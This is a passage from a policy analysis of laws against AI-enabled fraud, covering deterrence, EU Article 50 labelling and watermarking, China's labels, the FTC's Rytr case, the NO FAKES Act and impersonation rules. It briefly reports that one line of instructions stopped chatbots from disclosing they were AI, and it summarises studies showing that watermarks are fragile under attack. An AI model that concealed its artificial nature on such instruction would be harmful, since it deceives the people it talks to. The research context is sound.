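On the same account, a modest increase in sentences would do little. Suppose a fraudster faces a 1% chance of conviction and a sentence of 24 months, the middle of the range for level 16. The expected punishment is 0.24 months, or about a week. Two more levels would raise the sentence to about 30 months and the expected punishment to 0.30 months, or about nine days. The police could achieve the same by convicting one more fraudster in every 400, which would raise the chance of conviction to 1.25%. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act would add no expected prison time, because it leaves every maximum sentence unchanged.

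The chance of conviction is unknown but probably low. Figures reported by Citizen Portal imply that courts sentenced about 4,900 people under the fraud guideline in the 2024 fiscal year. The FBI received about a million complaints of online crime in 2025, or roughly 200 for each person sentenced. This ratio doesn't give the chance of being caught, because one offender may cause hundreds of complaints, state courts try some cases, and the guideline also covers theft and offline fraud. But most people who defraud strangers online clearly don't end up in federal court.

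A 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime much more than the severity of the punishment, and that making long sentences longer has little effect. Much of the research on deterrence concerns street crime, which people often commit on impulse. Organised fraudsters plan for months and might pay more attention to sentences. But a group that compares penalties is also likely to consider working from a country that rarely extradites anybody.

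This is a serious problem for penalties aimed at the scam compounds of Southeast Asia. An American sentence matters to the managers only if they expect to face an American court. The people who type the messages are easier to catch when the police raid a compound, and many of them are trafficking victims. Gressel and colleagues found that workers in the compounds routinely use chatbots, so a longer sentence for any use of AI would apply to the lowest workers as readily as to their bosses. It would not distinguish a coerced worker from the person who bought the face-swapping software.

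The case for deterrence is stronger for domestic offenders with something to lose. A person considering cloning a colleague's voice to approve a payment lives within reach of the police and may not realise how serious the crime is. Publicity might change that person's mind, as the Justice Department assumed when it asked the Commission to announce its drug sentencing changes publicly. But a warning that impersonating anyone to obtain money can already lead to 20 years in prison would work just as well.

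Even a penalty that deterred AI use might not reduce fraud, because some offenders would go back to human callers. The penalty would then reduce fraud only to the extent that AI makes each offender more productive, for example by letting one person run fifty conversations instead of five. Sentences under the fraud guideline already rise with the total loss and the number of victims. A fraudster who uses AI to steal ten times as much therefore already faces a longer sentence, and the prosecutor can prove the loss from the bank transfers.

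## Labels and disclosure: Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Disclosure rules are meant to let people know that a voice, picture or message came from AI before they act on it, whereas a longer prison sentence takes effect only after the police have caught somebody. The most detailed example is Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI. Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026.

Article 50 places some duties on providers and others on deployers, meaning people or organisations that use an AI system professionally. The table covers the three duties that matter for fraud. Its last two columns are inferences from the official text in the European Commission's *Article 50*.

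| Duty | Who has it | What a regulator would have to show | Does it depend on the fraudster's honesty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | Provider | The product talks to people without telling them | Mostly no |
| Mark output so that software can recognise it | Provider | The product's output has no working mark | No |
| Disclose deepfakes to the people who see or hear them | Deployer | AI made a particular item, and a particular person or firm used the system | Yes |

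A regulator can check whether a provider is meeting its duties by opening an account and trying the product, without needing a victim, a recording or a suspect. To enforce the deployer's duty, it must establish that the particular item was generated or altered with AI and identify the offender.

### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this duty to AI agents that write messages or negotiate for someone. Such an agent has to disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting.

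The provider is responsible for this disclosure, whoever uses the system. In the experiment by Gressel and colleagues, a single line of instructions stopped language models from disclosing that they were AI. A commercial chatbot would probably not comply with Article 50 if a user could turn off disclosure so easily.

The duty doesn't cover the main way scam workers use chatbots. When a worker copies a chatbot's reply into a messaging app, the victim is dealing with a person, and the guidelines exclude cases in which a person passes on the output.

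### Marking by the provider

Providers of systems that generate sound, images, video or text must mark the output in a form that software can read. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that this potentially covers narrow tools such as voice cloners as well as general-purpose systems. Providers must also give people a way to check for the mark, and the marks must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other companies' systems as far as technically feasible.

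The duty has an exception for standard editing and for changes that don't substantially alter the user's input. The European Commission counts grammar correction and translation as exempt. Cloning a particular person's voice, replacing a face and rewriting a text so that its style and meaning change all require a mark. If a fraudster wrote his own request for payment and had software translate it, the software's provider would therefore not have to mark the resulting email, whereas the AI Fraud Deterrence Act in the US would count the translation as AI assistance.

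Marks contain information about how content was made, and the Commission advises providers not to process information about the creator to mark it. A mark can therefore help show that AI was used and, if the mark belongs to one company, whose tool it was, but it won't identify the offender.

The marking duty took effect in two stages. The Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), has been in force since July 27, 2026. It gave providers of systems on the market before August 2 until December 2 to start marking the systems' output. That grace period has now ended (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The extension never applied to the other duties, and nobody has to mark content made before August 2.

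The maximum fine for breaking any of these rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. A voice-cloning start-up with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks at most €60,000, even though small companies with weak controls are a natural choice for fraudsters. National authorities do most of the enforcement, but the EU's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms.

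### Disclosure by the deployer

Deployers must label deepfakes as AI-made, and people must be able to see or hear the label without special software. The Commission's reading of "deepfake" includes realistic depictions of people who don't exist. Text doesn't count as a deepfake, and deployers must label AI-generated text only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. Even then, they don't have to label it if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

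Purely personal use is outside the rule, but an activity that regularly earns money is professional. Someone who clones voices for a living is a deployer and must by law disclose that the voice on the telephone is synthetic. Fraudsters will ignore this duty because disclosure would end the fraud. An authority could in theory fine them for the missing label, but only if it caught them, and the same limit applies to longer prison sentences.

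The direct effect of the deployer's duty on fraud is therefore close to zero. It mainly changes what honest advertisers, broadcasters and companies do.

Online platforms that only pass on other people's content are not deployers. Article 50 does not require them to preserve marks, though the Commission encourages them to. The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, lists prominent marking of deceptively realistic content among the measures the largest platforms may take against serious risks. This measure applies whatever tool made the content, so a platform can mark a doctored video without deciding whether AI was involved.

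### The code of practice

On June 10, 2026, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice drafted by independent experts, with one section for providers and one for deployers. The Commission and a board of national representatives have judged the code adequate, so companies that sign it can rely on its measures to show that they comply. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance in their own way.

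According to the European Commission (2026), 266 organisations had signed by November 18, including 103 that signed the section for providers. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and the voice company Resemble.ai. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, three Chinese developers of widely used open-weight models, are not on the list. Neither is the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, although Massin (2026), a Google executive, names it as a partner in promoting trust across platforms, alongside Google's SynthID watermark. Companies that haven't signed still have the same legal duties.

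The code asks providers to combine several techniques because no single one currently meets all the legal requirements, according to Tech Policy Press. The law firm Slaughter and May lists digitally signed metadata and imperceptible marks among the commitments. Providers who sign must also keep metadata marks they find in material users upload, as far as technically feasible, and forbid users to strip metadata on purpose, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry. A contractual ban will not deter someone who is already committing fraud.

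### How marks work and how they fail

Provenance metadata is signed information attached to a file that records how it was made and edited. The signature is a cryptographic code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can check. The check fails if somebody changes the record or the picture, so the information is very reliable when present. But it is easily lost. A screenshot is a new file containing the same picture without the record, and many apps discard metadata when they compress an upload.

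A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive a screenshot. An image generator makes tiny changes to many pixels in a pattern that its software can detect, and a voice generator can do the same with sound. Later changes to the picture or recording weaken the pattern. Playing a voice through a loudspeaker and recording it again adds noise and echo, and a telephone line removes some frequencies.

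Watermarks in text work through the choice of words. In a method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret rule divides the possible next words into two groups, and the generator favours one group. Suppose the groups are equal in size, so that ordinary text takes half its words from each, and that the generator takes 70% from the favoured group. A 200-word email from the generator would contain about 140 favoured words, and fewer than one in ten million ordinary emails of that length would reach that number by chance. A 20-word text message would contain about 14, but about 6% of ordinary messages of that length would reach that number too, so the watermark would prove almost nothing. Many frauds consist of short messages, and rewriting also dilutes the pattern.

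Tests so far suggest that marks are fragile under attack. Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025) tested nine audio watermarking methods against 22 kinds of distortion and deliberate attack, and none withstood them all. That is a demanding standard, since a fraudster in a hurry may not try to remove the mark. Kassis and Hengartner (2025) attacked several image watermarks. After the attacks, software could find the most resistant one in only 43% of the images. They consider the watermarks useless as a defence at that rate, but that rate would still help an investigator, because a mark that survives is strong evidence that AI was used.

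Metadata can disappear without any attack. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with provenance metadata to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description.

A fraudster can also avoid marks by choosing a different tool. Article 50 covers open-source AI systems, such as a finished voice-cloning program, but the guidelines exclude models released on their own. The Commission encourages but does not require developers to build marking into such models. Whoever turns the model into a working program for others has to add the mark. If a fraudster builds a private program from the model, only the fraudster could add the mark.

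Despite these weaknesses, marking by the provider helps where disclosure by the deployer cannot. Some fraudsters will use a popular commercial tool because it is good and easy to use, without knowing or caring that it leaves a mark. A bank that received a cloned voice or an invented face could then find the mark instead of relying on a detector's estimate. The mark would be most useful where the use of AI has no innocent explanation, as when a supposedly live call from a grandson contains synthetic speech in his voice.

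### What a missing mark tells the viewer

Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a video is AI-made, and that 40% of AI-made videos carry a mark while genuine ones never do. If software finds no mark, the viewer should lower that chance to 6.25%. Out of 1,000 such videos, 100 are AI-made. Software finds a mark in 40 of them, which leaves 60 AI-made videos among the 960 without a mark, and 60/960 is 6.25%.

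In general, if *p* is the initial suspicion and *m* is the share of AI-made items in which a mark can still be found, the suspicion after finding no mark is:

*p*(1 − *m*) / (1 − *pm*)

Even a perfect search for marks therefore reduces the suspicion by less than half, and 40% may be too high. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig found in 2025, before the marking duty applied, that only a minority of 50 widely used image generators marked their output adequately. That share should rise now that the duty applies.

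The fall is smaller for fraud, because *m* is the share among items that fraudsters send. If 20% of these items are made with a tool that adds a mark, and half of those marks survive until the victim receives the item, then *m* is 10% and the suspicion falls only from 10% to about 9.1%. The 40% figure comes from all AI content, most of which is made by honest people who have no reason to disguise it.

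The victim usually wants to know whether a message is fraudulent, not whether AI made it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are fraudulent and AI helped with half of these. With *m* still at 10%, five fraudulent messages carry a mark. If honest people use AI for 20% of their 900 messages and half of those keep the mark, 90 honest messages carry a mark.

| | Marked | Not marked |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 5 | 95 |
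| Honest | 90 | 810 |
| Share that is fraudulent | 5.3% | 10.5% |

On these figures, a missing mark slightly raises the chance of fraud, and a mark lowers it. The figures are invented, but the result holds whenever honest messages are more likely than fraudulent ones to carry a mark. A bank that treated every marked document as suspicious would mostly be investigating honest customers. It would do better to look for marks only where a genuine item could not have one.

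The Commission interprets the duty to inform people "at the time of first exposure" as applying when someone uses the checking tool to verify an item. Most victims will never do this. An employee on a video call, for example, may have no file to upload and no reason to look for one.

### Do labels make people trust everything else?

People may also draw too strong a conclusion from a missing label. The best-known evidence comes from a study of warnings about false news, in which Pennycook and colleagues (2020) asked Americans which headlines they would consider sharing. Without any warnings, people would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When some false headlines carried a warning, people would consider sharing 16.1% of those, but 36.2% of the false headlines without one. This increase for headlines without a warning, known as the implied truth effect, disappeared when true headlines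 also carried a label saying they had been verified.

An AI label differs from a warning because AI-made content can be true. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested AI labels on images in a survey of more than 1,300 people in the US and the EU. Labels made claims with AI-made images less believable, whether the claims were true or false. People also found false claims with human-made images more believable when other images carried labels. This side effect helps a fraudster who uses a stolen photograph or a human impersonator.

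Labels may do little to make AI-written text less persuasive, even when people believe them. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) had about 1,600 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policy, telling some that AI had written the text and others that a human expert had. Nearly all believed the label they saw, and the arguments were about equally persuasive either way.

None of these experiments involved a request for money, so they are weak evidence about how people behave during a fraud. A victim who thinks a relative is in danger may rely less on labels than someone rating headlines, or may trust any sign that the call is genuine. But the experiments and the arithmetic both suggest that public campaigns should not imply that unlabelled content is safe.

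### China's labelling measures

China has required labels since September 1, 2025, under measures from its internet regulator and three other government bodies. Providers must put a visible or audible label on many kinds of AI-made content and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The main difference from Article 50 is that platforms must also check what users upload. If the metadata identifies a file as AI-made, the platform labels it as such. If the metadata does not, but the user declares that AI made the file, the platform labels it as possibly AI-made. If there is no metadata label or declaration but the platform detects other traces of AI, it labels the file as suspected of being AI-made.

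The "suspected" label lets a platform act without proof, much as a bank can report a customer on suspicion. It can be applied when a fraudster removes the metadata and doesn't disclose the use of AI, but it is only as reliable as the platform's detector. The platform checks don't cover ordinary phone calls, where a cloned voice reaches the victim without passing through any system that could label it.

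## Holding AI companies liable: the FTC's Rytr case and the NO FAKES Act

A fraudster who clones a voice is often anonymous and abroad, but the company that supplied the software is usually easier to find and penalize. The company may also be able to stop some frauds before labels or warnings are needed. US regulators and legislators have therefore tried several ways of holding suppliers of AI tools responsible for what their customers do.

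### Supplying the means of deception

Under a theory called "means and instrumentalities", a company breaks US consumer law if it gives others the means to deceive the public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces that law. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) traces the theory to a 1922 Supreme Court decision. A clothing company had sold shops garments falsely labelled as wool. The shops knew the labels were false, so the company argued that it had deceived nobody, but the Court held it responsible for giving the shops the means to defraud their customers.

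The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, which ended the Rytr case described below, recognises at least three situations in which the theory may apply:

- The supplier gives sellers misleading marketing material, and the sellers repeat it to consumers.
- The product is deceptive in itself, like the false wool labels.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break consumer law. In a 1963 case, a clockmaker had licensed its famous name to a firm that it knew was using the name to mislead buyers.

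A chatbot or voice cloner has many legitimate uses and usually makes no claims of its own, so a case against its provider will normally depend on what the provider knew.

### The Rytr case

Rytr sells an AI writing service that offered 43 kinds of text, such as emails and advertisements, and added "Testimonial & Review" in April 2021. The FTC's *Complaint*, published in September 2024, describes a user who entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo". The service produced a review in which a delighted dog owner said their pet smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. For $29 a month, subscribers could generate unlimited reviews. According to Rytr's records, 24 subscribers generated more than 10,000 reviews each, and one generated over 39,200 in a single month for "replica" designer handbags and watches.

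The FTC charged Rytr with supplying the means of deception and with an unfair practice. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Rytr settled, and an order dated December 16, 2024 banned it from offering any service that generates reviews. Consumer Reports (2024), a consumer group that supported the case, argued that fake reviews persist because violators, and the platforms that tolerate them, face too few consequences.

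Ferguson and another commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, voted against both the complaint and the final order. Ferguson argued that the majority's theory would equally condemn the makers of pencils, printers and word processors, since anyone could use them to write a false review. In her dissenting statement, Holyoak (2024) objected that the FTC had no evidence that anyone had posted even one of the reviews, and had ignored the benefits of a drafting aid. An honest dog owner, for example, might read the draft, remember that the shampoo had made the shedding worse, and add that to the review. In letters to critics, the FTC (2024) replied that the case was narrow and did not mean that every company offering to generate reviews was breaking the law.

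The FTC reversed itself a year later, when Ferguson was chairman and the Commission had only one other member. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported the decision on December 22, 2025. The FTC said the complaint had not described a violation of the law, because it showed neither that anyone had published the reviews nor that Rytr knew or had reason to know they were used to deceive people. It said the order therefore protected nobody, and that it burdened innovation, contrary to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which had told the agency to review its past orders. Rytr agreed to the reversal.

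The dissenters were right that the complaint left a gap, but the evidence might have supported a stronger complaint. The subscriber with 39,200 reviews was generating more than 1,200 a day, too many to come from personal experience of handbags and watches. The FTC could have argued that anyone at Rytr who looked at the account had reason to know what the reviews were for. The comparison with pencils is also weak here, because a pencil maker has no record of what its customers write. The reversal leaves open whether a company that noticed such an account and did nothing would be liable.

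The FTC could easily prove the use of AI in the Rytr case because it had the company's records of what its system had written and for whom. But it had no published review and no one who had been misled by one. Fraud victims usually have the opposite problem, since they can show the deception and the loss but not that AI was used.

### The dropped rule for suppliers

In March 2024, having just issued a rule against impersonating businesses and government bodies, the FTC proposed extending it to the impersonation of individuals. The proposal would also have made it unlawful to supply goods or services while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone would use them for unlawful impersonation. The FTC gave AI platforms that create images, video or text as an example of such suppliers.

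The FTC's first draft, in 2022, had no such knowledge requirement, and many commenters warned that it could punish suppliers who didn't know what their customers were doing. Some commenters supported the draft because many scammers are beyond the reach of US courts but buy services from US companies. The revised version covered payment processors and internet companies as well as AI companies, so the FTC would not have needed to show that AI made a voice. The FTC would still have needed to connect the supplier to the impersonation and show what the supplier knew or should have known.

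Technology groups objected that companies would have to look for misuse at their own expense. The FTC had said the proposal would create no compliance costs, but the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz disputed this. The firm was probably right, because a company that can be liable for misuse it has reason to know about will want to check its customers. The checks might still be worth the cost, but the FTC had not estimated it.

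In December 2024, the FTC decided not to proceed with the supplier provision "at this time", giving no reason beyond "further consideration" (Federal Register, 2024). The commissioners who had brought the Rytr case were still in the majority, so the change of administration does not explain the decision. The FTC's *Regulatory Agenda* for 2026 lists the impersonation rule among its current rulemakings but does not include the agency's plans for it.

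### The NO FAKES Act

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give every person a property right over the use of their voice and appearance in a "digital replica", a highly realistic, computer-generated representation that people can readily identify as that person. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 18, 2026, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes Passes* (2026). The committee reported it to the full Senate six days later. Like the AI Fraud Deterrence Act, the bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

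The bill would allow lawsuits against three main groups:

| Possible defendant | What makes them liable | What they must know | Fixed damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person who publishes a replica | Making it public without permission | That it is an unauthorised replica | $5,000 per work |
| An online platform | Leaving it up after a valid notice | The notice or a court order is enough | $25,000 per work, or up to $750,000 without a good-faith effort to comply |
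| A company that supplies a cloning tool and is not an online platform | Offering a tool that meets one of three tests | That the tool meets a test | $25,000 per product |

Someone who deliberately avoids the knowledge is treated as having it. A claimant can recover actual losses and the violator's profits instead of the fixed sum if they total more. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) also reports the $750,000 maximum for platforms.

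A tool meets the tests if it is primarily designed to replicate "a specifically identified individual or individuals" without permission, if it has little other commercial use, or if the supplier markets it for that purpose. Congress used nearly the same three tests in 1998 for devices that break copy protection. An app sold as a way to talk in a particular singer's voice would probably meet them. A service that clones any voice a user uploads probably would not, because it is not designed to replicate a specific person.

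The bill also states that suppliers of other tools are not liable for replicas that their customers publish. This protection seems to hold even if the supplier knows about a particular customer's misuse, which makes the bill more lenient towards general-purpose tools than the means and instrumentalities theory.

### How far the right reaches fraud

Blackburn, one of the bill's main sponsors, presents it as a measure against scammers as well as a protection for artists. But the bill covers a replica only if someone displays, transmits or otherwise makes it available to the public. A cloned voice on a phone call to one pensioner is probably not public, and neither is a private video call like the one at Arup. The bill also does not cover a skilled human mimic or a genuine recording replayed in a false setting, because neither is computer-generated.

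The NO FAKES Act would give the right to sue to the person imitated. If a fraudster cloned a man's voice to cheat his grandmother, only the grandson could sue under the bill, and only if the call counted as public. He might be able to claim the fraudster's profits, but his grandmother would have no claim under the bill for the money she lost.

The bill would do more against fake celebrity advertisements for investments. An actor impersonated in a video ad on a social network could send the platform a notice, and the platform would lose its protection from liability if it did not remove the video as soon as feasible. Platforms that mainly host users' uploads would also have to remove later copies that match the video's digital fingerprint, a code that identifies the file or its content. A fraudster may be able to avoid a match by editing the video slightly, depending on how the platform makes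 its fingerprints.

The notice requires only a good-faith belief that the video is an unauthorised replica, so the platform can act before anyone proves how the fraudster made it. The uploader can object that the video is not a replica, but must give a notarised signature and contact details and accept the authority of a US court, which few fraudsters would do. The actor would have to prove that the video was computer-generated only if the case went to trial.

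The actor could also ask a court clerk to order the platform to identify the uploader, without first proving the case to a judge. This might help identify the offender, although the platform may have only a false name.

### What a defrauded person must prove

A victim cannot sue under the FTC Act, which only the agency can enforce, and the NO FAKES Act would help only people whose own likeness somebody copied. Most victims would have to rely on ordinary state law, such as a claim that the AI company was negligent. Suppose a woman sends $15,000 to a caller who sounds like her grandson and then sues a voice-cloning company. She would have to prove four facts, each on the balance of probabilities:

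| Fact | Evidence that might prove it | How the claim could fail |
|---|---|---|
| AI made the voice | A recording with a watermark, or the fraudster's files | Nobody recorded the call |
| The company's system made it | The company's own watermark or records | Several tools could have made it |
| The company was at fault | Tests of its safeguards, internal documents, rivals' better checks | It took reasonable care |
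| She would not have paid otherwise | Her account of why she believed the caller | She might have believed a human impostor |

The grandson's testimony that he never called proves the impersonation but none of these four facts.

Like Italy's test of worse consequences, the last fact requires a comparison with a call that never happened. Suppose that 4% of people pay when a stranger pretends to be a relative in trouble, and 10% pay when the voice is a clone. If everyone who would believe the stranger would also believe the clone, then 4 of every 10 people deceived by a clone would have paid anyway. The chance that the clone made the difference is therefore 60%. In general it is:

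(success rate with the clone − success rate without it) / success rate with the clone

This probability is above 50% only if the clone more than doubles the success rate, and nobody has measured these rates in real frauds. The compliance rates in the texting experiment by Gressel and colleagues give about 61%, but the experiment was small, the request was harmless and no cloned voices were used. A company could also point out that, according to the FTC, older Americans reported losing $213 million to romance scams in 2021, before ChatGPT and cheap voice cloning were available.

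The company might also argue that if it had refused the fraudster, he would have used a rival's product and the woman would have lost the same $15,000. That may well be true, but if every company could use this argument, none would ever be liable, and a court might reject it for that reason alone.

Even a provider that clearly supplied the tool can argue that someone else committed the crime. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely because the terrorist group used services open to everyone. That decision concerned a particular anti-terrorism law, but AI companies would cite it to defend against claims based only on their offering a generally available tool. A claim based on a specific failure, such as ignoring complaints about one customer, would be stronger.

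### When nobody can name the tool

Suppose an expert is sure that the grandson's voice was synthetic but thinks five companies' products are equally likely to have made it. Each company then has a 20% chance of being responsible, and the woman loses against all five, even though the scammer certainly used one of their products.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court faced a similar problem. The claimant's mother had taken a harmful pregnancy drug sold by many companies, and nobody could tell which one had made her pills. The court allowed claims against companies that together had a substantial share of the market, with each paying in proportion to its sales. Some other states have refused to follow the decision, and its approach would suit voice cloning badly. The drug companies used the same formula, but voice-cloning companies differ in their safeguards,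 so a company that checked every customer would pay for frauds committed with a less careful rival's product.

The tool is even harder to identify if the fraudster used an open-weight model. If an expert does identify it, the woman must still show that its developer was at fault for releasing it, or for releasing it without some precaution. This is much harder than showing that a company let a customer clone a stranger's voice, because the developer never dealt with the fraudster and cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. The developer may also be a foreign company or a small research group with no money to pay her. A company that runs an open-weight model as a paid service is in a different position, because it can refuse customers.

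### Judging the safeguards directly

A regulator could avoid these problems by testing a provider's safeguards instead of tracing a fraud. An official would open an account, upload a recording of someone who had not agreed to have their voice cloned, and see whether the service cloned it. The regulator would need only a legal standard for what the service must prevent, not a victim, a recording of the call, an expert, or a guess about what the victim would otherwise have done.

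In 2025, Consumer Reports ran a similar test on six voice-cloning products. Four of them, from ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, had no technical check that the speaker had consented and only required the user to tick a box confirming they had the right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI had made cloning without consent more difficult. The companies may have changed their products since then, so the results are better evidence that the test method works than of how the products work today.

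Results like these would also help a court decide whether a company was at fault. A company whose only check was a tick box could argue that it followed normal practice, since most of the products tested did the same. But US courts have held since a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios that a whole industry can be careless, and the better checks at two companies would show that more was possible.

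Testers would need to try many voices and methods, because a check that stops one attempt may not stop the next. If 60 varied attempts all failed, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of similar attempts would succeed. They would also have to repeat the test after major updates. A fraudster with more time might still find a method they had missed, such as playing a recording into the microphone when the service asked for live speech.

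US consumer law gives this approach only partial support. The ban on unfair practices covers conduct that is "likely to cause" injury, so it does not strictly require a completed fraud. But Holyoak insisted on proof of harm, and when the FTC reversed itself in the Rytr case, it required both a likelihood of injury and a comparison with the tool's benefits. Congress or a state could avoid the dispute by requiring a specific safeguard.

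Consumer groups had suggested something similar in the Rytr case, asking the FTC to make the company restrict output when a prompt was clearly meant to produce reviews in bulk. The FTC declined, saying its ban on review services was broad enough. A rule against bulk generation would have let honest customers keep the drafting aid that Holyoak defended, though it would not have answered her complaint that nobody had proved any harm.

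### Innovation, speech and other tools

Ferguson argued that it was too early to regulate an industry whose potential nobody understood, and that the threat of liability would discourage honest companies from making useful tools. The concern about liability is strongest when a company cannot tell in advance what it must do, as with a duty to act on whatever it had "reason to know". A start-up facing such a duty might refuse unusual customers or leave the market. A rule requiring a specific safeguard is more predictable, but the safeguard can become outdated and may cost a small company proportionately more than a large one.

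A rule based only on actual knowledge has a different problem, because a company can avoid liability by never checking what its customers do. The NO FAKES Act partly addresses this by treating deliberate avoidance of knowledge as knowledge. Under the Act, voluntarily using a tool to remove content does not by itself count as knowledge of a violation, so a platform does not increase its legal risk merely by looking for deepfakes.

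Free speech is a harder objection. Ferguson warned that the Rytr theory would let the government ban Microsoft Word because someone might write a fake review with it. A consent check is much narrower, since it leaves users free to write anything and to use their own voices. But it would block a satirist who wants to clone a politician's voice, and software cannot easily tell satire from fraud when the user uploads the recording. The NO FAKES Act excludes parody, news and commentary from liability, but a company worried about lawsuits may refuse those uses anyway. Providers could let satirists apply for permission, though this would cause some delay and require staff to judge what counts as satire.

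Fraudsters can also switch tools. Suppose that 40% of voice-cloning frauds use one company's product, that a new consent check blocks 90% of these, and that three-quarters of the blocked fraudsters succeed with another product. The company would see a 90% fall in misuse, but total voice-cloning fraud would fall by only 9% (0.4 × 0.9 × 0.25). A rule covering all commercial services would prevent more fraud. If those services accounted for 80% of the frauds, the check blocked 90% of these, and half of the blocked fraudsters succeeded with an open-weight model, the total would fall by 36% (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5).

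These percentages are invented. The most important is the share of fraudsters who can switch, which will probably rise as open-weight models become better and easier to install. Fraudsters who move to a private copy leave no account or payment records for investigators to find, so a rule that prevented some frauds could make the remaining ones harder to trace.

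## Offences defined by the deception, whatever the tool

Even a fraudster who uses a private copy of a voice cloner has to pretend to be somebody else. A law against that pretence applies whichever tool the fraudster used. Such a law is called technology-neutral because its conditions do not mention the technology. The wire fraud statute is the most familiar American example. The FTC has a newer rule of this kind, and a bill in Congress is nearly technology-neutral.

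### The FTC's impersonation rule

The FTC's rule on impersonating government and businesses took effect on April 1, 2024. It prohibits falsely posing as a government body, a business or one of their officers, and misrepresenting a connection with them, such as an endorsement. "Officer" includes ordinary employees, and "business" includes charities. The pretence must be material, meaning roughly that it could affect a consumer's decision, and must take place in or affect commerce. The FTC added these two conditions after the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a free-market group, objected that the draft seemed to ban dressing up as a Microsoft executive for a Halloween party. The Federal Register (2024) contains the rule and the FTC's reasons for it.

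The FTC does not have to prove intent. To get refunds for victims, it needs to prove only the violation and the resulting harm. For civil penalties, which the FTC put at up to $53,088 per violation in April 2025, it must also show that the impostor knew, or should have known, that the conduct was deceptive and against the rule.

The general ban on deceptive practices already made this conduct illegal, so the rule mainly changed the remedies. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the FTC could not use its usual court procedure to recover victims' money. The rule lets the agency go straight to federal court to recover it. Otherwise, the FTC must first obtain a final order in its own proceedings, which an appeal can delay, and then prove in a second case that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

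The FTC's impersonation rule applies whether or not the scammer used AI. The FTC gave a dozen examples of impersonation, including a website at "rnicrosoft.com", but kept them out of the rule because scammers' methods change. In an endnote, it cited voice cloning as a reason not to treat the list as complete. In a case like Arup's, the FTC would have to prove that somebody had posed as the finance chief, but not how they did it. A call to head office can establish the impersonation.

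The rule's main gap is that it doesn't cover impersonation of private individuals. A call in a grandson's cloned voice falls outside it, unless the scam also involves, say, a fake police officer. Fake romantic partners fall outside it too. According to the FTC, people reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors in 2025, of which nearly $1 billion went to business impersonators and about $920 million to government impersonators. Much of the other $1.6 billion probably went to impostors whom the rule does not cover. The FTC has not adopted its 2024 proposal to add individuals.

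### Results so far

The FTC brought five cases in the rule's first year and a dozen by June 2026. By late October it had obtained more than $80 million in redress, according to Newsroom America's *FTC Removes 19 Imposter Websites and Secures Over $80 Million* (2026). The defendants include sellers of debt relief, health insurance and business opportunities. The FTC's summaries describe whom the defendants impersonated, but not how they produced their calls and advertisements.

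The $80 million in redress is a little over 2% of the almost $3.6 billion that people reported losing to business and government impersonators in 2024 and 2025. The comparison is rough because some of the redress may relate to earlier losses.

Winning a case also does not guarantee recovering the money. Superior Servicing, a student loan scheme, allegedly posed as an affiliate of the Department of Education. A court entered a judgment of almost $46 million against one defendant but suspended part of it because she could not pay. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Secures Permanent Ban Against Student Loan Debt Relief Scammer* (2026) reports that $184,731.71, about 0.4% of the judgment, was due immediately, along with several company bank accounts and a Tesla. In October 2026, Newsroom America reported a $106.8 million judgment against a debt relief scheme that had posed as banks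 and government agencies. The FTC's $80 million total, published a week later, cannot include all of it.

### The AI Fraud Accountability Act

Senators Tim Sheehy and Lisa Blunt Rochester introduced the *AI Fraud Accountability Act of 2026* (S. 3982) on March 4, 2026. Prosecutors would have to prove that the defendant falsely posed as a real or imaginary person in a "digital impersonation", meant it to be taken as genuine, and intended to defraud somebody of money or another thing of value. Despite the bill's name, they would not have to prove that anyone had used AI.

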